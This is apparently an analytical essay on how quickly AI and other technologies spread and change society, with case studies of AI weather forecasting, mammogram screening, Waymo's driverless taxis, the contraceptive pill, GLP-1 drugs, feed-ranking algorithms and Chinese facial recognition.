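Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit of goods a year. It assigns 10 of them to redesign the work for two years, then 5 for a third year. Each person-year of redesign creates one unit of know-how, which adds 0.4 units to the firm's yearly output from the following year on.

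| Year | Staff redesigning work | Measured output | Growth in measured output | Output including know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | −10.0% | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 94 | +4.4% | 104 |
| 3 | 5 | 103 | +9.6% | 108 |
| 4 | 0 | 110 | +6.8% | 110 |
| 5 | 0 | 110 | 0% | 110 |

The firm's measured productivity falls by a tenth in the first year, although its staff produce as much as before if we count the know-how they build. Measured productivity then overshoots. Someone who saw only the third and fourth years might report a dramatic acceleration, but the firm has made a one-time gain of 10% and stopped growing. It doesn't recover its lost output until the fifth year.

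The J-curve can explain why modest gains stay hidden for a few years, but it is much less able to explain how a large acceleration could stay hidden. Unrecorded investment would have to rise by 1% of GDP every year to hide one percentage point of national growth. In the United States, that means an increase of more than $300 billion in the first year and a further increase of the same size in the second. Firms whose executives use AI for an hour and a half a week are probably not reorganising on that scale.

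Even optimists expect some delay. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) predicts that AI will take five to eight years to show up in productivity data, compared with fifteen for computers. Messer founded an AI company, and the forecast is little more than an informed guess.

### Do general-purpose models spread faster?

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that general-purpose models make much of this work unnecessary. A language model takes instructions in ordinary words, reads a firm's existing documents, and can operate software made for people. A machine that can take a person's place requires fewer changes to the organisation around it, as Besiroglu argued about general AI.

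First use has spread quickly. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year. A reader of the AI as Normal Technology newsletter commented that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost any other companies' ever has. Revenue growth is better evidence than the number of users, because customers have to pay.

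In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), from the same newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a product to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but its effect depends on how long people use it and for what. The 40% of adults who used AI in 2024 did so for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. The later figures also show a gap between trying AI and relying on it. Only 16% of the employees Gallup surveyed used it daily in 2026, and in December Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses used it.

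But one of their examples supports the other side. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically without anyone having to retrain or reorganise anything. Some barriers to adoption are faults in the product, and developers can fix those quickly.

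Other barriers are unrelated to the product. American air traffic controllers still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Chen and Stratton found that programmers in software firms write far more code with AI agents but don't finish significantly more projects. General-purpose models have sped up the adoption stage, but there is little sign yet that they have sped up reorganisation.

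AI could be important even if organisations adopt it slowly. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts many of the points about delay but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

Narrow AI is harder to introduce, because somebody has to build, test and sell a separate system for each job. But each system can fit its job exactly, and in one field narrow AI took over part of the work within about two years.

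### Weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services. Its main model uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and water will move. On 25 February 2025, ECMWF also began running an AI model, which it describes as the first of its kind in regular service at an international centre. The AI model learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It produces a 15-day forecast in minutes and, according to ECMWF (2025), uses about a thousandth of the energy that the physics-based model uses.

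AI models first rivalled physics-based forecasts in research papers in late 2022, so the move to daily use took a little over two years. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) puts the new model's medium-range errors 5% to 15% below those of the physics model for most variables. In July 2025 the centre added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts at once to show users the range of possible scenarios, and in 2026 it added forecasts of waves and snow cover.

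Forecasters adopted the AI model quickly because almost nothing else had to change. They could test it on decades of recorded weather without putting anyone at risk, then compare each new forecast with the real weather a few days later. The same organisation sent the same kind of data to the same users. The physics model kept running, so forecasters could compare the two models' forecasts whenever a storm threatened.

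Weather forecasting is one of the fastest adoptions of narrow AI on record, even though lives can depend on a storm forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that safety concerns slow adoption therefore needs a qualification. As their comparison of chess and driving already suggests, high stakes slow adoption mainly when nobody can test a system without exposing people to its mistakes.

The older system is still needed alongside the AI model. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, by Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, says that most AI weather models learn from ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather and start from its physics-based estimate of current conditions. The thousandfold energy saving applies to one step of forecasting, much as the fall in sequencing costs applied to one step of work in biology.

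### Reading mammograms

Testing takes much longer in medicine. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A randomised trial with about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results had shown a 44% fall in reading work, about what one would expect if nine in ten scans needed one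 reader instead of two.

The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the full results came out in January 2026. Researchers had to wait about two years after each scan to learn which cancers the radiologists had missed, and better software could not have shortened that wait. By the time hospitals had the evidence, the software being tested was nearly five years old.

Demand for radiologists has still held up, as Jones pointed out. The trial helps explain why, since a radiologist still read every scan. If screening takes up a tenth of a radiologist's week, cutting it by 44% frees less than two hours, which a busy hospital can easily fill with other patients. That helps a country short of radiologists, but it does not make many of them unnecessary.

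### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis replace a driver's whole job. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest service in the United States. The figures below come from Oh's *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (2026) and FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* (2026), a forecasting page that collects Waymo's announcements.

| Date | Paid rides a week |
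|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" |

Waymo's rides grew tenfold in 22 months, and then the announcements stalled. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), the company aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which now looks out of reach. FutureSearch reports that weekly driverless miles still rose from 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November, and estimates that Waymo provides between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week. The company served six metropolitan areas in February and 15 by the autumn. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that it plans to expand its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027.

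The safety record on city streets is very good. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%, or about 183 instead of 1,024. For the second comparison, Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

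Waymo did this analysis itself, but used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, so outsiders can repeat the work. However, Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and the human figures exclude freeways. American drivers average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles are too few to measure the effect on deaths with any confidence.

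The expansion ran into trouble on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them after Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that in one incident three cars entered the same closure on Highway 101. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted them in California.

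Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal regulators are investigating why the cars pass stopped school buses. Most of these incidents happened after a software update that should have prevented them. Regulators are also looking into a January collision with a child near a school. Waymo reported no injuries from the problem with closed freeway lanes, and it had corrected how its cars respond to police hand signals before filing the recall for that fault. Updating the software in thousands of cars is much quicker than retraining thousands of drivers.

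The safety record doesn't show that the ban is too cautious. Waymo's published comparison doesn't cover freeways, so it couldn't have reassured the regulator about them. A self-driving car can have far fewer crashes than a person and still fail in a rare situation that almost any person would handle, and at freeway speed one such failure could kill several people.

The service is also still tiny. Americans drive more than 60 billion miles a week, so Waymo's share is about one mile in ten thousand. If its mileage kept growing by half every six months, it would account for a tenth of American driving in eight or nine years. That would take nearly five million cars at today's mileage per car, and they would have to drive in snow and on country roads and freeways.

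### What made adoption fast or slow

| | Weather model | Mammogram software | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to find mistakes | Days | About two years for missed cancers | Hundreds of millions of miles for the worst crashes |
| Who answers for a mistake | The weather centre, which can check it against the old model | The radiologist and the hospital | The taxi company |
| Outside permission | Little or none | Approval as a medical device | State permits and federal safety rules |
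| What else has to change | Very little | Who reads which scan | Cars, depots, maps and support staff |

Quick feedback probably matters most, because it makes the other obstacles easier to overcome. A regulator or an insurer can approve a system sooner if a few weeks of use show how often it fails. Rare, serious failures are the hardest case, since even an excellent record leaves doubt about how likely they are.

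Liability can slow the adoption of AI or speed it up. A radiologist who is liable for a missed cancer has good reason to keep reading the scans, however accurate the software is. Waymo is liable for its own cars, so it doesn't have to persuade each driver to trust the system. But while one reckless taxi driver doesn't get the others banned, Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a fault in a few can lead to the whole fleet losing permission to operate.

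Better AI would remove some of these obstacles but not others. It could stop cars from entering construction zones, and it might help researchers design shorter trials. But even if it predicted today which women will turn out, over the next two years, to have a cancer that screening missed, a hospital could not check the prediction before then.

### Firms built around AI

Waymo built a new taxi service around its self-driving software rather than waiting for taxi companies to reorganise. Manufacturers once built new factories around the electric motor in the same way. If new firms can replace old ones, it matters less how slowly the old ones change. Many of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as established habits and workflows, apply mainly to organisations that already exist.

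Newcomers avoid only part of the delay. They still need permits, customers, practical knowledge that nobody has written down, and money. Waymo, for example, announced a $16 billion investment round in February 2026. Newcomers also can't replace every existing organisation, since no start-up can open a rival court system or take over a country's air traffic control. Change would therefore come sooner in taxis, software and retail than in government or hospitals.

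A company like Waymo still uses narrow AI within an existing organisational form. Its software makes every driving decision, but people choose the cities, decide when a car is safe enough, and answer to the regulator. When California withdrew permission, people at Waymo took the cars off the freeways.

Other AI-based firms might not be relying on narrow AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. The post argues that such AI would have to think much as people do and could hardly be called normal technology. It would also not be narrow, because running a company involves pricing, hiring, law and strategy.

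The company might look the same from outside, with a board, shareholders and a chief executive who signs the papers. But people would still run it only if they could reject the AI's advice. If rivals that always followed such advice grew faster, a chief executive who stopped to question it might lose customers and then their job. Firms could then reorganise much faster than they do now, because they would no longer wait for people to decide.

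## Can society change quickly while output grows as before?

People can change how they live before firms reorganise. Soon after a new technology arrives, a couple can put off marriage or a household can buy less food, and national output may barely move. Kokotajlo's objection to measuring AI's progress by output depends on this possibility, since power could shift before growth does.

Researchers have measured the social effects of four technologies well enough to test whether society can change quickly while output grows as before. Two come from biotechnology, the contraceptive pill and the GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, and two are narrow AI, facial recognition software and the algorithms that rank social media feeds.

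### The pill and women's careers

The FDA approved the pill in 1960. By 1965, 41% of married American women under 30 who used any contraception were taking it. Most young single women had to wait until about 1970, because doctors could not legally prescribe it to an unmarried minor without a parent's consent, and in most states people were minors until 21.

Women's lives changed quickly in the 1970s. Their share of first-year law students rose from 10% in 1970 to 36% in 1980. Almost half of female graduates born in 1950 married before they were 23, compared with fewer than 30% of those born in 1957. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) examined how much of this change the pill had caused.

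The economists thought the pill worked in two ways. A woman who wanted to become a doctor no longer had to choose between abstinence and the risk of a pregnancy that would end her training. In typical use, about 3% of women on the pill become pregnant each year, compared with 12% of those relying on condoms. The pill also let other people delay marriage, so a woman who finished her training at 27 still had plenty of single men to choose from. This second effect helped even women who never took the pill. In the economists' model, it also left some women worse off, because men came to prefer wives with good careers.

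To separate cause from coincidence, Goldin and Katz relied on differences in when states changed their laws. California and Georgia let minors get contraception without a parent's consent in 1968, Mississippi in 1969 and Arkansas in 1970. Such a mixed group suggests that the women's movement did not determine the timing. The economists used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in early marriage among graduates from states that had changed their laws with changes among graduates of the same age from states that had not.

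Access to the pill lowered the share of female graduates who married before 23 by 2.1 to 3.2 percentage points. That share fell 8.7 points in total between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s, so the pill accounted for 24% to 37% of the fall.

The estimate for careers is larger but rests on weaker evidence. Goldin and Katz attribute to the pill a rise of 1.2 to 1.6 points in the share of female graduates working as lawyers or doctors, out of a total rise of 1.7 points between 1970 and 1990. They compared women born in different years across the whole country, so anything else that helped younger women could have inflated the result. Bailey lists the women's movement, new household appliances, laws against discrimination and the unrest over civil rights and Vietnam, all of which came at about the same time as the pill.

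American income per person stayed near its 2% trend throughout. If anything, GDP overstated the gain in output, because it counts a lawyer's salary and her children's nursery fees but not the unpaid care that mothers used to give at home.

### Was it the pill or abortion?

Abortion is the most serious rival explanation, because many states made it legal, and let young women consent to it, in the same few years. Goldin and Katz controlled for whether abortion was legal but not for whether a minor could get one without her parents' consent. *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (Myers 2012) controlled for both. Myers also checked when each state's law had changed, using statutes, court rulings and newspapers of the time, and got a different date for the pill from Goldin and Katz in 27 states.

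With the new dates, access to the pill had little or no effect on how many women married or gave birth young. Legal abortion cut the share of women who married before 19 by 4.1 percentage points, or by 5.5 points where minors could consent to it. Most of this drop came from fewer marriages following unplanned pregnancies. Myers suggests that the pill made each sexual relationship less likely to lead to a pregnancy but also led more teenagers to have sex, so the number of pregnancies hardly changed. The published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers 2017), reaches the same conclusion.

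The dispute isn't over. In *Erratum/Addendum*, a correction to an earlier study, Bailey still credits the pill rather than abortion with helping women delay motherhood. A later study, *The Multigenerational Effects of Legal Access to the Pill on Infant Health*, supports that view. Noghanibehambari, Slusky and colleagues (2026) find that women who could get the pill as minors put off having children, that their daughters got more education, and that the daughters' babies were 12 to 16 grams heavier at birth. The gain for each baby is very small, but it appeared two generations after the laws changed.

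The evidence on education has weakened. Deneault (2024), in *Power of the Pill?*, combined Myers's dates with survey data from 2009 to 2019. With the usual method, early access to the pill appeared to raise the share of women who finished college, but the effect disappeared with newer methods that better handle laws changing at different times in different places. Deneault can't rule out a real effect, and also finds that trends in women's education already differed in states about to legalise abortion, so those laws are hard to use as a test too.

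Women's careers and marriages changed quickly while growth stayed steady. The pill is the most famous case of a biotechnology changing society, but how much of this change it caused is much less certain than it seemed in 2002. If Myers is right, a change in the law accounts for most of the shift to later marriage.

### Weight-loss drugs

GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy imitate a gut hormone that makes people feel full. They began as treatments for diabetes, and the FDA approved Wegovy for weight loss in 2021. According to Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026), 11% of American adults now take one to lose weight, up from 3% in 2024.

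The same polls show obesity falling from a record 39.9% of adults in 2022 to 36.8% in 2026. The drugs could explain the whole fall if about 28% of current users had dropped below the threshold for obesity and nobody else's weight had changed. That is plausible, since many users lose a lot of weight, but it isn't proof. Gallup relies on self-reported weight. Government surveys, which measure people, found a fall from 41.9% to 40.3% by 2021–2023, which was too small to be statistically significant, according to CBS News.

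The timing also allows for other causes. In *Is the US seeing a turning point in obesity rates?* (Fuchs, 2026), the epidemiologist Benjamin Rader describes a study of more than 16 million adults that suggested obesity was already falling in 2023, before most of today's users had started taking the drugs. Rader is moderately confident that the drugs are having an effect but says there is no definitive proof. Another specialist points to changes in habits after the pandemic. In one forecast, obesity still rises to 46.9% by 2035, although Rader notes that many such models use data from before the drugs became popular.

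Shopping has changed more visibly. Business Standard's *Weight-loss drugs cut UK grocery spending by £1 billion, study finds* (2026) reports that British households with at least one person on the drugs bought 415 million fewer food items in the year after starting. The £1 billion drop is less than 1% of what Britain spends on groceries. Some of these households would probably have eaten less anyway, because people start the drug when they have decided to lose weight. Households that spend less on food can also spend more on clothes, or on the drug, so the money stays in the economy.

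### Do the drugs help people work?

The most careful estimate of how GLP-1 drugs affect work comes from Denmark, where official records link prescriptions to sick leave, jobs and income. *The Labor Market Impacts of GLP-1s* (Daysal, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,011 people who started Ozempic in 2018 or 2019. It matched each with someone of the same sex, similar age and similar health who started four years later. Both groups eventually chose the drug, so they should resemble each other more than users resemble non-users.

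The share of the early group on long-term sick leave (more than 30 days) fell by 0.95 percentage points from 5.5%, a drop of 17.3%. Employment and income did not change measurably over four years, and the results rule out a rise of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.7% in income. This is partly because Danish sick pay replaces most of the income many workers lose, so someone who recovers faster earns little more. The savings go to employers and the state, and average about 1.5% of annual earnings for each employed person who started the drug.

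If 11% of a country's workers took the drugs and each spent 0.95 percentage points less of their time on long-term sick leave, the country's total working time would rise by about 0.1%. This one-time gain would equal less than three weeks of ordinary economic growth. The estimate leaves out short absences and any improvement in how well people work, but it assumes that everyone benefits as much as these Danish patients, most of whom were being treated for diabetes.

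*GLP-1–Induced Weight Loss and the Female Obesity Penalty* (Diamond 2026) finds far larger effects among American women who took the drugs to lose weight. Diamond compared them with similar women who wanted to start but hadn't. After a year and a half or more, marriage or cohabitation had risen by 29 percentage points among women who had been single, and employment by 27 points among those who had been out of work. Women who already had jobs did not move to better ones, and existing couples did not split up. Diamond concludes that part of the penalty for obesity falls on women when they first meet a possible partner or employer.

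These numbers probably overstate the drug's effect. A woman who has decided to look for a job or a partner may be more likely to start the drug now instead of later, and matching can't remove that difference. Daysal and colleagues found broadly similar results for Danes who took Wegovy for weight loss and those on Ozempic, so diabetes alone doesn't explain the gap. But even a quarter of the effect on partnerships that Diamond found would be a large social change, and almost none of it would show up in GDP.

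The drugs' effects seem easy to reverse. Gizmodo's *Ozempic Is Quietly Reshaping Our Shopping Habits* describes a study in which about a third of households stopped taking the drugs, and their grocery bills returned to their earlier level. Some then bought more sweets than before. Three-quarters of the Danish patients were still on treatment after four years, but only 40% to 60% of insured American patients stay on it for one year, perhaps because the drugs cost patients less in Denmark. American insurers have little financial reason to keep patients on the drugs. Wing, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do GLP-1 Medications Pay for Themselves?*, find no savings on other medical care even five years after people start.

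### Feeds ranked by software

Feed-ranking algorithms are probably the most widely used narrow AI. They predict which posts a person will look at, share or reply to, and show those posts first. Billions of people see the results every day, most without paying, so GDP includes the advertising revenue but very little of any effect on users' moods or opinions.

The best-known study of social media's effect on mental health used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges, which began at Harvard in February 2004 and continued until the site opened to the public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health*, by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), compared changes in students' answers to a national health survey at colleges that already had Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard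 deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of poor mental health. The economists put this at roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job, and think students felt worse because they compared themselves with others.

More selective colleges tended to get Facebook earlier, so the method relies on the assumption that their students' mental health would otherwise have followed the same path as other students'. A bigger problem is that the study, though good evidence about social networks, is almost no evidence about narrow AI. Facebook introduced its algorithmic News Feed only in September 2006, as the expansion through colleges ended, so the students in this comparison were mostly looking up one another's profiles.

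During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test the effects of feed ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). They randomly gave some of the more than 20,000 users in each trial a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the sites and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not change measurably.

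Critics noted that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed was not the normal one. Three months may also be too short to undo years of use. The experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people while politicians and newspapers kept writing for the algorithm that everyone else used. Changing individual voters' feeds would therefore not show whether ranking makes politics angrier by rewarding angry politicians.

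In a related experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), quitting Facebook altogether improved mood slightly. People who quit for the six weeks before the election scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who quit for only one week. Braghieri and his colleagues found an effect of similar size in the opposite direction at colleges.

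Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, do find political effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds without the company's help. A general-purpose language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic rules. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, the extension showed some people fewer of these posts and others more. Those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Americans' feelings had previously taken about three years to change by that much. Nobody knows whether the shift lasted after the experiment.

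*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 American X users. Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked feed for seven weeks made their views on several current issues more conservative but did not change which party they supported. Switching users the other way had no comparable effect, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch.

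This may help explain the 2020 result. The people in that trial had used ranked feeds for years, so the algorithm could already have had an effect that turning it off would not remove. But the two studies cover different platforms with different rules, and X's ranking in 2023 is not evidence about Facebook's in 2020. The X study does show that one company can shift its users' opinions within weeks by changing a narrow system.

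### Facial recognition and protest

China's local governments buy facial recognition software to identify people on street cameras. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether protest leads officials to buy the software and whether it works. The paper combines news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. Purchases of facial recognition rose in the quarter after unrest in the same area.

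The economists used the weather to test whether the software worked. Protests often die down by themselves, so counting them before and after a purchase would not show its effect. But people are more likely to gather on some days than on others for reasons unrelated to politics. Weather that normally favours protest led to less of it in places that had bought more facial recognition. The software companies also produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning such a contract than before it, including products for private customers.

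The main weakness is the data on protest. News reports miss many protests in a country that censors the news, and a government that buys more cameras may also get better at keeping protests out of the news. It may also spend more on ordinary policing. Cameras can make each person less willing to join a protest without stopping one that many thousands join at once. In November 2022, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other heavily watched cities protested against Covid-19 restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

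Of the four technologies, this one comes closest to what worried Kokotajlo. A narrow tool made it harder for people to challenge their government, and this would not have been visible in the growth figures. The figures might even have improved, since the software firms' new products add to GDP.

### Speed, scale and reversal

| Technology | How fast it acted | Best estimate of its effect | How easily the effect reverses |
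|---|---|---|---|
| The pill | A few years after each law changed | 2 to 3 points fewer graduates married before 23 (disputed) | Anyone can stop taking it, but careers and family sizes last for life |
| GLP-1 drugs | Months for weight and shopping, years for sick leave | 17% less long-term sick leave among Danish patients | Spending and much of the weight return when people stop |
| Ranked feeds | Ten days to seven weeks | About 2 points in 100 in feelings towards the other party | Turning off the ranking may not undo it |
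| Facial recognition | Purchases rise within three months of unrest | Less protest when the weather favours it | Only the government can remove it |

The fastest effects are easy to dismiss because they are the smallest for each person. A social media feed that shifts opinions by two points can decide a close election if it reaches most voters, whereas a drug has to change bodies one at a time. How easily a change can be reversed depends less on the technology than on who controls it and what people do in the meantime. A patient can stop an injection next week, but someone on a Chinese street cannot opt out of the cameras. A woman who became a surgeon in 1985 remained one after she stopped taking the pill.

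### Measuring the pace of social change

Society can change quickly without the rate of change increasing. Americans born in 1900 lived through the spread of cars, radio, antibiotics and television, and each of these changed family life and politics too. Evidence that social change is speeding up would have to show that today's changes are faster than those, and no estimate in the table does.

Women's entry into the professions sped up in the 1970s and then slowed. Their share of professional jobs, excluding schoolteachers and nurses, hardly changed between 1950 and 1970, then rose from 19.9% to 27.4% by 1980. Over the next twenty years it rose by about five points a decade. Society can therefore have its own level effects, in which a barrier falls, behaviour changes quickly and the pace then slows.

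Whether the pace slowed can depend on the unit. Goldin and Katz give women's share of lawyers and doctors for three separate years, from which one can calculate the pace in percentage points or in odds (the number of women for each man).

| | 1970 | 1980 | 2000 | Points gained per decade, before and after 1980 | Growth in odds per decade, before and after 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and judges | 5.1% | 13.6% | 29.7% | 8.5, then 8.1 | 2.9 times, then 1.6 times |
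| Doctors | 9.1% | 14.1% | 27.9% | 5.0, then 6.9 | 1.6 times, then 1.5 times |

Change among doctors sped up after 1980 when measured in percentage points but slowed slightly when measured in odds. Both measures are valid, but odds are usually better for long comparisons because a share can't go above 100%, so its growth in percentage points must eventually slow whatever is happening in society.

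Adoption speed is easier to compare across decades, and the two drugs spread at roughly similar speeds. Five years after the FDA approved the pill, 26% of married women under 30 were taking it. Five years after it approved Wegovy, the number of people taking GLP-1 drugs for weight loss equals about 30% of the number of obese adults. The groups and prices differ, and some users are not obese, but nothing here suggests that Americans adopt biotechnology much faster than they did sixty years ago. Growth in the use of GLP-1 drugs may already be slowing. Earlier Gallup figures, which seem to count everyone who had ever taken one for weight loss, rose from 5.8% in early 2024 to 12.4% in 2025, and the equivalent figure for 2026 is 15%.

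Software spreads faster than that, and the experiments on X suggest it can also change opinions faster once it has spread. That is the best reason to think narrow AI could speed up social change. But researchers have no comparable experiments on newspapers in 1900 or radio in 1935, which also reached millions of people and may have changed opinions just as quickly.

A better test would use perhaps forty indicators, chosen before anyone looks at recent trends. They might include age at marriage, family size, religious attendance, the jobs that men and women do, how people spend their time, what they die of and how they feel about political opponents. Researchers would find the decade in which each indicator changed fastest, using odds for anything measured as a share. With eight decades of data and no acceleration, about five of the forty should have changed fastest in the most recent decade.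 If fifteen did, society would probably be changing faster than before, regardless of how fast output was growing.

Researchers would have to choose the list of indicators before looking at the data, because it is easy to find fast change by looking for it. They study the pill and social media because so many people already believed that these had transformed society, and few study the inventions that changed nothing. The indicators would also have to be fairly independent, since later marriage, smaller families and women's careers tend to move together and could make one change look like three. A war or a pandemic could produce the same cluster of fast changes, so the pattern would have to last for more than one decade to count as acceleration.
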